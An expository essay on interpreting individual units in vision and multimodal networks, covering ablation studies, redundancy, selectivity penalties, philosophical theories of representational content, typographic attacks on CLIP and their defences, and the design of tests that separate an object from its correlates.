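In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the search to sound. They gave three language models recordings, such as angry voices, and separately gave them sentences, such as "The speaker feels angry". For each label, they listed the units most distinctive for the recordings and the units most distinctive for the sentences. A label's two lists overlapped far more than chance would predict, and more than lists for different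 labels did.

The shared units also affected the models' answers. The team calculated from text alone how activations for "happy" differ from those for another emotion, then added that difference to the shared units while the model Qwen2.5-Omni processed silent audio. At its strongest, this change made the model answer "happy" every time, up from 20% without it. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, ablating a task's shared units harmed that task before it harmed the others. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy began to fall after 1,618 units were ablated, while accuracy on the other tasks did not fall until about 72,000 were. The effects were weaker in one of the three models, which also receives a written transcript of any speech.

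Lin, Yang and colleagues also checked whether the shared units depended on a particular word. They replaced the labels in the sentences with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry", and found largely the same units. Ablating them had almost the same effect. This shows that the units don't depend on the spelling of one word. But "furious" and "angry" occur in similar contexts, so the units could be responding to either a topic or a concept.

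## Whether the network uses the unit: removing and activating units

A unit affects the network's answer only through the weights of later layers. If those weights are close to zero, or if their effects cancel out, the network would give the same answer without the unit, no matter how reliably the unit responds to an object.

Networks contain information that they don't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in a picture until it made no mistakes. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the picture. In the final layers, a simple classifier could read the total count from the list for one shape's patch with over 90% accuracy. Yet replacing that list with one from a picture with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier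 read the count poorly, but copying a shape's list from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture changed the answer from one to two. Each list holds hundreds of activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate single units, but a single unit could show the same mismatch between what a classifier can read from it and how it affects the answer.

To test whether a network uses an object unit, most studies ablate the unit by setting its output to zero. Researchers could also fix the output at its average value. Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods and found that fixing units at their averages did more damage than setting them to zero, so the size of an ablation effect depends partly on the replacement value.

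### Selective units and overall performance

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues asked whether a network's most selective units are also its most important. They ablated units one at a time in three networks: a small one for handwritten digits, a convolutional one for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared each unit's mean selectivity for its preferred class with how much ablating the unit increased the network's error on test pictures.

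In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In later layers, where object detectors are most common, selectivity and importance were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of how a network works. They added that they measured selectivity only for classes, and selectivity for features might give different results.

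### The bed unit and the worst of 365 classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show how much individual classes depend on specialised units. Their main example is unit 115 in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places, which responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points.

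The small overall drop is compatible with the large drops in individual classes. An average fall of 0.2 points across 365 classes adds up to 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them.

But the worst of 365 results would look bad even if removing a unit only changed answers at random. Zhou and colleagues report 200 test pictures per class, so 23 points is 46 pictures. Suppose that removing a unit turns 5% of the answers in each class from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. The expected change is zero, but the change in any one class has a standard deviation of

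√(0.10 / 200) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The worst of 365 classes would typically fall about 2.9 standard deviations below the average, a loss of 6.5 points. With 100 pictures per class, the number Bau and colleagues give for the Places validation set, the loss would be about 9 points.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain losses of 23 or 50 points, though it may have added a few points to each. The 10-point losses are less certain because they are close to what chance alone could produce. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction, so we can't tell how close.

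Other results in the study suggest that much of the damage is real. The gains were slight, whereas random changes would produce gains as large as the losses. Ablating random weighted combinations of units hurt the worst-hit class less than ablating single units did, although the researchers picked the worst class in the same way. They also trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most. On two other copies, it was right 38–39% of the time, whether it used the units' class selectivity or their overlap with labelled concepts. Such predictions would almost always be wrong if the worst-hit class were random.

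Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective unit tends to reduce overall accuracy less, but they found that it reduces accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The two teams agree on much of the evidence and differ mainly over which kind of damage makes a unit important.

### Ski resorts with four, 20 and 492 units removed

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their Places network by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in training pictures. They then tested the effect of removing groups of units on new pictures, which avoided choosing the worst result after the fact. They measured how well the network separated the class from all others using balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

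| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for identifying ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results for ski resorts are typical. On average over the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

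Balanced accuracy makes the damage look smaller than it is. If the intact network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, its score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resort images. Without the four units it would recognise about 28%, and without the 20 about 7%.

The 77.7% is harder to interpret, because a network that recognised 85% of ski resorts but also labelled 30% of all other pictures as ski resorts would score about the same. Something like this may have happened, since the network with only 20 units left in the layer got almost every other class wrong. Those units evidently carry much of the information that separates ski resorts from other scenes, but the score doesn't show that the network could still pick out ski resorts from a realistic mix of pictures.

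Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tend to match objects and other concepts better than units important to one class or none. This links a unit's importance to how well it localises a concept. It also helps explain why class selectivity is a poor guide to importance, since a unit that detects an object well may help the network recognise many kinds of scene.

An experiment with altered pictures supports the idea that the network uses these units. The team changed the pixels of a ski-resort photograph, too slightly for people to notice, until the network classified it as a bedroom. Units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas became more active where there were no such objects. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the units important to the original class or the new one changed most.

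### Necessary, sufficient and redundant units

Suppose a network has two snow units, and later layers recognise a ski resort if either is active. Neither unit is necessary, because either is sufficient if the rest of the network is intact. Removing one therefore changes nothing, but removing both prevents recognition. An ablation study that removed one unit at a time would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use snow to recognise ski resorts.

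Redundancy of this kind is common in CLIP. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, note that many neurons encode the same concept, so when one is removed, others make up for it. Later layers can also adjust to the damage, which researchers call self-repair. To work around this, the team calculated what each neuron contributes to the output through later attention layers, which combine information from different patches. They then replaced only that contribution with its average. Doing this for a whole layer reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, compared with 52.3% when they fixed the neurons themselves at their averages, which lets later layers adjust. Each neuron's contribution mattered for fewer than 2% of pictures, so an average over all pictures would hide most of its effect even without self-repair.

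Redundancy can differ between concepts in the same model. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, switching off 23 neurons identified with Van Gogh removed his style from the pictures, but switching off all 14 neurons identified with dogs did not stop the model from drawing dogs. The Van Gogh neurons also carried information about unrelated concepts, so removing a concept by switching off units doesn't show that the units served only that concept.

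Even when removing a group of units changes the answer, other groups may matter too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that a few neurons from a group were usually enough to produce the change, and that often two separate parts of the group could each produce it. The result also depended on how close the model already was to giving a different answer. This may be one reason why removing the bed unit hurt recognition of youth hostels more than bedrooms. If the network's score for "youth hostel" is only slightly higher than its scores for similar classes, a small drop is enough to change the answer.

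Removing random units as a comparison helps rule out that any damage of the same size would have the same effect. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) reports that removing selected groups of connected units from a transformer version of CLIP reduced accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number at random reduced it by 0.81. The comparison shows that the selected units matter to the model's answers, but not what each of them does.

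*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A unit is causally relevant if changing it changes the network's behaviour. Its causal role is the job it does. To identify that role, researchers need to predict which results should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. A snow unit might raise the score for ski resorts, lower the score for beaches, or help later layers find the horizon. Removing it could reduce accuracy in all three cases.

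A unit's role can even be the opposite of what its responses suggest. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that, in the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing activity patterns associated with certain classes hurt performance on other classes more than on those classes. The patterns may suppress the classes they respond to, as some inhibitory neurons do in the brain, or the information that matters for the answer may have moved to a different part of the network.

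### Networks trained to be less selective

Ablation shows how a trained network copes without a unit that it developed with. It can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the quantity that training minimises to

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

With a negative α, training penalises units for responding more to one class than to others. With a positive α, it rewards them.

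In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at 0.12, accuracy was no lower than in the ordinary network. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network tested.

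The networks might have kept their selectivity by spreading it over combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. These combinations also became less selective overall as the penalty increased. But in the last two convolutional layers, the best combinations stayed about as selective as before, so late layers may have kept much of the same information in a different form.

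Highly class-selective units are therefore not necessary for good classification, but a network that develops them can still depend on them. The penalty also applies to selectivity for classes, not for objects. A bed unit that responds to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels is less class-selective than one that responds only to bedrooms, so it might survive the penalty. The result doesn't show that scene networks could do without object detectors.

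Leavitt and Morcos also co-wrote a follow-up, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), which found that selectivity in the early and middle layers of a ResNet-50 rose sharply at the start of training and then fell. Penalising selectivity from the start lowered the network's final accuracy, but penalising it only after the first five passes through the training pictures made little difference.

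In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high, and removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones. This seems to conflict with the 2018 finding that selectivity and importance are unrelated in later layers. The results may differ because Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more units together, while the 2018 comparison removed them one at a time. If several selective units have the same function, only removing them together would show that the network depends on them.

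### Removing trees and adding doors

Removing a bed unit from a scene classifier can only show the unit's effect on classes such as bedrooms, because the classifier outputs the name of a place. An image generator outputs a picture, so researchers can look for the object itself. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) and the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues examined generators that turn a list of random numbers into a realistic scene. The units in these generators are active before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" is active where trees will appear rather than detecting trees.

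To measure whether a set of units U causes an object c, the 2018 team forced the units on and off and calculated the average causal effect:

effect of U on c = average amount of c with U on − average amount of c with U off

A separate segmentation model measured how much of the object class c appeared in the pictures. This guards against mistaking units that are merely active where the object appears for units that help produce it. For example, a unit might match trees well because it draws the sky around them, and switching it off would then leave the trees in place.

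In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues took a generator of church scenes and removed the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%, while buildings remained, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The 20 units therefore help produce trees, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained without them, so other units must be able to produce trees too.

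Some objects were harder to remove. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units chosen for each object removed most people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs. Redundancy could also explain the result. A similar generator of dining rooms had 31 units in one layer that matched tables or their parts, so removing 20 units may leave enough others to produce tables.

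Switching units on tests whether they are enough to produce an object. When the researchers switched on 20 door units at one place in a church scene, a door often appeared there, in a size and style that matched the building. This worked well on walls, especially where there was already a window, but almost never on a tree or in the sky. The door units are enough only in a suitable setting, because later layers can cancel their effect, so where a door can appear must depend on more than these 20 units.

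### An ablation that would test for snow

The ski-resort experiment shows that a unit that responds to snow helps the network tell ski resorts from other scenes. It doesn't test whether the network knows anything about snow. Removing the unit could lower accuracy by the same amount even if the unit contributed only to the ski-resort score and didn't affect how the network processes a snowy street.

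*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) leaves a similar gap. It ranks units by how closely they are tied to the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat. Removing the highest-ranked units first harmed the classification of other Birman photographs more than removing the lowest-ranked first. This is evidence that the network uses those units to recognise the breed, but the test does not require the network to find a tail.

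A test for snow could use pairs of photographs of the same place with and without snow, including streets, forests and car parks as well as ski slopes. The network has no output for snow, so researchers would train a simple classifier to detect it from the activations in the layer just before the output. They would leave that classifier unchanged, ablate the snow unit, and measure precision and recall for snow on new pictures. They would also train classifiers for sand, fog and water and measure how ablating the snow unit affects them. If the network uses the unit for snow in general, snow detection should get worse in every kind of place, while detection of the other materials should hardly change. If snow detection gets worse only on ski slopes, the network uses the unit for something narrower.

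The counting experiment shows that a classifier can extract information that the network itself does not use, so the researchers should also check the network's own scene scores. If the network uses the snow unit, removing it should move the scores for a snowy street closer to those for the same street in summer. The researchers should also repeat the test with all the snow units removed, in case one unit makes up for another.

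In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test for faces. They took a model that handles pictures, sound and text and retrained it so that units with similar responses lie close together on a map. The model can report what is in a picture, so its answers directly test whether it recognises the category. When they suppressed the 10% of units in the vision part that were most selective for faces, the model almost completely stopped identifying faces, but it still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories barely affected its recognition of faces.

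AlKhamissi and colleagues also activated face units. When they pushed 15% of them towards their response to faces, the model detected a face in nearly every picture, whatever the picture showed. The effects were much weaker for bodies, scenes and objects. They conclude that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive faces. This is stronger evidence than the ski-resort result that the model uses units to recognise the category they respond to, but it applies to a large group of units. The preference for faces in the model's face region was also modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, so a group can be essential to recognising faces even if its members would be poor face detectors on their own.

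## The object or something that goes with it: what a unit's response is about

Ablation can show that a network relies on its airplane unit to recognise airfields, but the result could be the same if the unit responded to wing shapes, smooth metal or the open sky above a runway, because these occur together in most photographs of airfields. Unit 150, which Bau and colleagues found in a scene network, picks out ImageNet's airplanes fairly accurately, but a unit that responded only to long, pale shapes with wings might do about as well.

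### When a response counts as a mistake

The content of a response is what the response is about, and philosophers usually tie it to the possibility of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. She is wrong because her mental state is about cats, but she would be right if it were about small things moving along the ground.

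A simple causal theory holds that a response is about whatever causes it, but then no response could be a mistake. If unit 150 also fired at kites, kites would be among the causes of its response. The response would then be about airplanes or kites, so firing at a kite would not be an error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a fox that someone mistakes for a dog, and reports that no solution is generally accepted.

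One proposal is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This would exclude a fox in fog, but not a kite in bright sunshine. For a network, the conditions in the training pictures are the obvious candidates for normal ones. But if airplanes and runways nearly always appear together in those pictures, both count as normal causes of the unit's firing.

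Labelled test pictures can have the same defect. Freiesleben imagines researchers who look for a network's representation of basketballs using pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. Whatever they find could equally well represent orange.

### The frog and the moving dot

The standard example in this debate is the frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) observed that a frog will starve among motionless food but leap at any object that is the size of an insect and moves like one. To find out why, they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects in front of the frog's eye.

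One group of fibres responded best to a small dark object that moved in jerks. These fibres didn't respond to a change in the general lighting, to the straight edge of a large object, or to a colour photograph of flowers and grass that Lettvin and colleagues moved in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and the two moved together. The team was tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

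These experiments separate the bug-like object from its surroundings better than most tests of network units separate an airplane from a runway. However, the fibres also fired at an object on a magnet, when there was no bug. This response either misrepresented the object as a bug or correctly represented it as a small, dark, moving thing. More recordings could show more exactly what makes the fibres fire, but they couldn't settle which of the two the response represents.

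### What the airplane unit's function could be

Many philosophers try to settle what a response is about by appealing to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even if it fails to pump, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Similarly, a response can be wrong if it has a function that it sometimes fails to perform.

In a network, training would have to take the place of natural selection. Some philosophers allow learning and conditioning to create functions, and training is similar in that weights take their final values because of their effects. But training on Places rewards only correct scene labels. If unit 150 has the function of detecting airplanes, that must be because firing at airplanes helped the network choose labels such as "airfield" and "hangar".

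On Fred Dretske's information-based account, a response indicates a condition, in the strict sense, only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the response occurs, given suitable background circumstances. The response represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Unit 150 falls far short of this standard. Airplanes are so rare in ImageNet that most of the unit's responses there are probably false alarms, as most are for AlexNet's Monarch units. A looser standard might require only that firing makes an airplane more likely, but firing probably makes a runway and an open sky more likely too.

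Even a perfect correlation would not settle what a response is about, as Dretske illustrates with ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets could have the function of indicating low oxygen or only the direction of the magnetic field. If someone lures the bacteria upwards with a bar magnet, the bacteria have made an error only if the function is to indicate low oxygen. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Barry Loewer replied that a creature stops learning when it dies, which completes the list of ways it can detect the condition, so the response could still be about that list. For a network whose weights no longer change, the list is complete when training ends. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron responds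 to a costume, a drawing and a printed word, but it can't learn another cue without more training.

Ruth Millikan decides what a response is about by looking at the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. The consumer in the frog is the prey-catching system. It helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so she concludes that the frog's response is about frog food. The consumers of unit 150 are the later layers of the network. During training, their weights came to raise the scores for airfields and hangars when the unit fired, because those labels were often correct. Firing at an airplane in a museum would have raised the wrong scores. On this account, the response might be about aviation scenes, in which case firing at the museum's airplane would be a mistake even though an airplane is there.

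Paul Pietroski objects to this kind of result with a story about imaginary creatures, the kimu. The kimu like the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Millikan's theory implies that their response to red is about the absence of snorf. But the kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the implication. In the network's case, she could reply that the presence of an airplane best explains why the same response was useful for several different labels.

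Karen Neander asks what a sensory system was selected to respond to. The frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so it can't have been selected for responding to it. The system responds to small, dark, moving things, and on her view that is its content. Unit 150 similarly can't detect whether something can fly, only how it looks. Its response would be about a visible arrangement, perhaps a pale body with wings, and responding to a kite that looked like that would not be a mistake.

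Errors are still possible on Neander's account. When Bau and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a ski resort, bed units fired at places where nothing looked like a bed. That would be an error if the units' function were to respond to the look of beds.

The emotion neurons that Goh and colleagues found in CLIP also fit this account. A happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the word "joy". The team notes that these neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, which may not match what the person pictured feels. When a miserable actor smiles for the camera, the neuron's response is wrong only if it is about the actor's feelings.

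Another view is that what a response is about depends on how the network uses it now, whatever its history. Goh and colleagues found that a lightning neuron helps CLIP match pictures with "I feel powerful". For emotion words like this one, they took the neuron that contributed most, artificially raised its activation on a blank picture and confirmed that the word's score rose. On this view, a response to lightning may be partly about power.

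But current use makes errors hard to define. If a part's function is just what it does in the system, it can't fail to perform that function, so errors have to be defined by an outside standard, such as the task of labelling scenes correctly. Freiesleben combines use with selectivity. He says that part of a model represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing it takes away the concept's role in the model's predictions. He means "represents" in the way a variable in a physical law represents mass, so his definition doesn't imply that a unit has a mental state.

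The accounts disagree about the same unit:

| Account | Function of unit 150 | Content of its response | Firing at a kite that looks like an airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Indicating a condition that its firing guaranteed in training | Perhaps none, because its firing guaranteed no such condition | No clear answer |
| Millikan | Helping later layers to choose the right scene label | An airplane or an aviation scene | Usually a mistake |
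| Neander | Responding to certain visible features | Those features, such as a pale body with wings | Correct |
| Current use | Whatever its output does to the scores | Depends on the task | A mistake only relative to a task |

Critics argue that functions are too indefinite to determine content. Fodor, for example, argues that if flies and small dark moving things always coincide, selection can't favour snapping at one over the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. The heart's thump always accompanies its pumping, but only the pumping helped animals to survive.

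This reply doesn't cover cases in which both features were causes. The frog caught food by responding to small dark things, and both the darkness and the food contributed to its survival. Unit 150 is similar. Training strengthened its connections because wing-like shapes contributed to an airfield score, which led to a correct label. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the many replies to the indeterminacy objection is convincing.

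Neander's account is the most useful for studying networks because it turns much of the dispute into the question of which visible features the unit responds to, which experiments can answer. The other accounts also depend on the answer, since nobody can say what a response was useful for without knowing what causes it.

### Words printed on pictures

Typographic attacks separate an object from a cue by adding misleading text to a picture. Alec Radford noticed that CLIP was using text to classify pictures and suggested such attacks to Goh and colleagues, who were studying its neurons. They first put handwritten labels on household objects, then printed the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It classified 74.2% of the pictures correctly without the added text.

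| Printed text | Target class | Share of pixels changed | Pictures classified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

An attack didn't count as successful if the classifier had already chosen the target class for the unaltered picture. The rates reflect well-chosen words rather than typical ones, because the team found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text, and found "shark" by searching the class names for short ones that worked. On *SCAM*, a later and broader benchmark of photographs with real misleading text, accuracy fell by an average of 26% across the 99 models tested, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies such attacks on household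 robots.

The attacks seem to exploit neurons that respond to both an object and related words. Neuron 1330 responds to piggy banks, to dollar signs and to words such as "price" and "cheap". OpenAI reports that forcing this neuron to fire can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Another neuron responds to waste containers and to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces. Each neuron's activation is a single number at each place in the picture, so later layers can't distinguish a container from a word by that number alone. The attacks' success rates don't measure the effect of any one neuron, because printing a word on a picture changes many activations at once.

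### Reading the label or weighing it badly

The attacks could mean that CLIP reads labels instead of recognising objects, or that it registers both the object and the word but gives the word too much weight.

One published example fits the idea of bad weighting. Before the attack, the classifier's probabilities for a photograph of a Chihuahua were 17.5% for "Chihuahua" and 7.3% for "French bulldog". With "pizza" printed on the photograph, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7%, and the probabilities of the two breeds fell to 1.5% and 0.5%. But "Chihuahua" still ranked third out of 1,000 classes, and four of the top nine were dog breeds.

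In a softmax, the ratio of two classes' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so the pizza score does not affect the comparison between the two breeds. The Chihuahua was 2.4 times as probable as the French bulldog before the attack and about three times as probable afterwards. The word therefore outweighed the evidence for a Chihuahua without removing what distinguished the two breeds. This is only one picture, though. In another, with "iPod" printed over a meerkat, both "weasel" and "hamster" ranked above "meerkat".

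Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Dyslexify*, a study that removed the effect of the text. They examined transformer versions of CLIP, in which one list of activations gradually gathers information from all the patches of a picture. At each layer, they trained one simple classifier to recognise the object from this list and another to recognise the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half to above 99% at the final layer in every model.

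The team then looked for the attention heads that carried the word. An attention head is a component that moves information between patches, giving each patch a weight. Hufe and colleagues printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

share of attention on text = weight on patches with text / weight on all patches

adding the results over the photographs. Starting with the highest-scoring heads, they ablated a head's contribution to the summary list if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by a percentage point.

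Ablating no more than about a tenth of the attention heads raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on a set of ImageNet pictures with misleading words, and by up to 31 points on other sets. Since this required no retraining, the models must already have had information about the objects, which the words had overridden. Gradually shifting these heads' attention away from the image patches, instead of ablating them, also weakened the words' effect, which is further evidence that the heads carry the text's influence.

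An earlier defence against misleading text in images supports the same conclusion. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a method by Azuma and Matsui that makes CLIP more robust to such text by adding a learned token before the class name in the text input, without changing any of CLIP's weights. The image encoder's output is unchanged, so it must still contain usable information about the object.

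Newer work also finds parts of CLIP's image encoder that specialise in text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that adjusting the attention weights of a few such parts, without any training, protects CLIP from typographic attacks better than supervised defences or other training-free ones. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) notes that models such as LLaVA reuse CLIP's image encoder and probably inherit its vulnerability to these attacks.

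So most of the evidence favours bad weighting, at least for the network as a whole. Freiesleben makes a similar point about other kinds of attack. Adding noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, although the panda's shape should overrule any gibbon-like texture. People also find it hard to ignore text. In the Stroop test, they are slower and make more mistakes than usual when they name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP can't take longer over a difficult picture, and when Goh and colleagues gave it the same task, its error rate was very high.

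It is less clear that the waste-container neuron makes a mistake when it fires at the word "trash". CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, and captions often repeat the words in a picture, so responding to the printed word would often have helped. If content depends on what training favoured, the neuron may be doing what it should, and the mistake arises when someone uses CLIP to name the main object in a photograph. If content depends on the present task, the same response is an error, because a dog with "trash" printed over it is not a waste container.

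### Texture, snow and fingers

Other cues are harder to separate from the object than a printed word is. An airplane's smooth metal skin is part of the airplane, while a runway is only part of its usual surroundings. Freiesleben distinguishes features that define a class, such as an object's shape, from likely clues that people use, likely clues that people don't, and spurious features that are useful only in a particular collection of pictures. In his example of a network that sorts sweaters from shoes, laces are a clue people use, a fine knitted texture may be one they don't, and the background is spurious.

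Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested people and networks on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape about 96% of the time, while those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet did so only about 22% of the time. After the same kind of network was trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings, the figure was about 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training pictures.

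This test measures a whole network's answers, so it doesn't show what any one unit responds to. A network that relies mostly on texture could still contain units that respond to shape. To test unit 150, researchers could show it an airplane with the texture of knitted wool and a teapot with the texture of aircraft metal. If it responded only to the teapot, its response would be about a material, even though it had separated airplanes from other things in ordinary photographs.

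Background can also mislead a network. Freiesleben cites a well-known classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Its creators deliberately trained it on pictures of wolves with snow and huskies without snow, so the example shows that a network can learn such a shortcut, but not how often this happens.

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for shortcuts in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They selected the units in the last hidden layer that mattered most to each of a range of classes. Workers saw the pictures that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and judged whether those regions were part of the object. Many of the units responded to backgrounds or other things that accompany the object. One unit selected for sticking plasters, for example, responded to the fingers wearing them.

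A unit that responds to fingers could be selective for the "Band Aid" class, and removing it could reduce accuracy on that class, but it would still be wrong to call it a plaster detector. Highlighted regions are better evidence of what a unit responds to than class scores are, but they may not distinguish an object from one of its parts. If a wing is highlighted, the unit could respond to wings, or it could respond to airplanes and be most active at their wings.

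### What a synthesised image leaves open

Synthesised images can offer evidence about the feature a unit responds to, because the search that makes them changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Goh and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. They considered whether it was responding to something the two share, such as a resemblance between a cat's eyes and headlights. But the synthesised images included a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as a car's metal and corners, so they concluded that the unit responds to two separate things.

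That is a reasonable use of the method, but the images depend on more than the unit. Freiesleben points out that they change with the starting picture, the exact quantity the search maximises and the random numbers it uses. People also tend to look for familiar objects in the images and may overlook a texture that contributes more to the unit's activation. Even a clear picture of an airplane on a runway wouldn't show how much the airplane and the runway each contributed.

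Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that images synthesised to visualise a unit can be completely misleading. They built networks that behaved normally on photographs, but in which the search for an image that strongly activates a unit produced an unrelated picture that they had chosen. They did this by adding a circuit that distinguished natural photographs from the inputs that arise during the search and let a different signal through in each case.

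Ordinary networks have no such circuit, but the team found that many of their layers also process synthesised images very differently from photographs. A synthesised airplane may therefore excite unit 150 by a different route than a photograph does. The synthesised image can suggest a feature to test, but the test should use photographs.

### Separating the airplane from the runway

A good test varies the object and the correlate independently. For unit 150, researchers could collect 250 photographs of each of four kinds: airplanes on runways, airplanes elsewhere, empty runways, and scenes with neither. They would match the airplanes in the two groups for size, type and viewpoint. They would also check for airplanes in the distance, since a speck above an "empty" runway would spoil the comparison. Suppose the unit's average activations were as follows (all the numbers are invented):

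| | Runway | No runway |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 14 | 9 |
| No airplane | 6 | 1 |

Comparing airplanes on runways with scenes that have neither gives a difference of 13, which looks like a strong response to airplanes. The other two cells show that only part of it is:

effect of the airplane = [(14 − 6) + (9 − 1)] / 2 = 8

effect of the runway = [(14 − 9) + (6 − 1)] / 2 = 5

The unit responds to both the airplane and the runway. The airplane adds 8 to its response and the runway adds 5, whether or not the other is present.

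Other units could produce the same difference of 13 for different reasons. A unit that responded only to runways would average 14 for both kinds of runway picture and 1 for the other two. A unit that needed the combination would average 14 for airplanes on runways and 1 everywhere else. To detect the second case, researchers can compare the effect of an airplane on a runway with its effect elsewhere:

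interaction = (airplane effect with a runway) − (airplane effect without one)

The interaction is 0 for the unit in the table and 13 for the unit that needs both.

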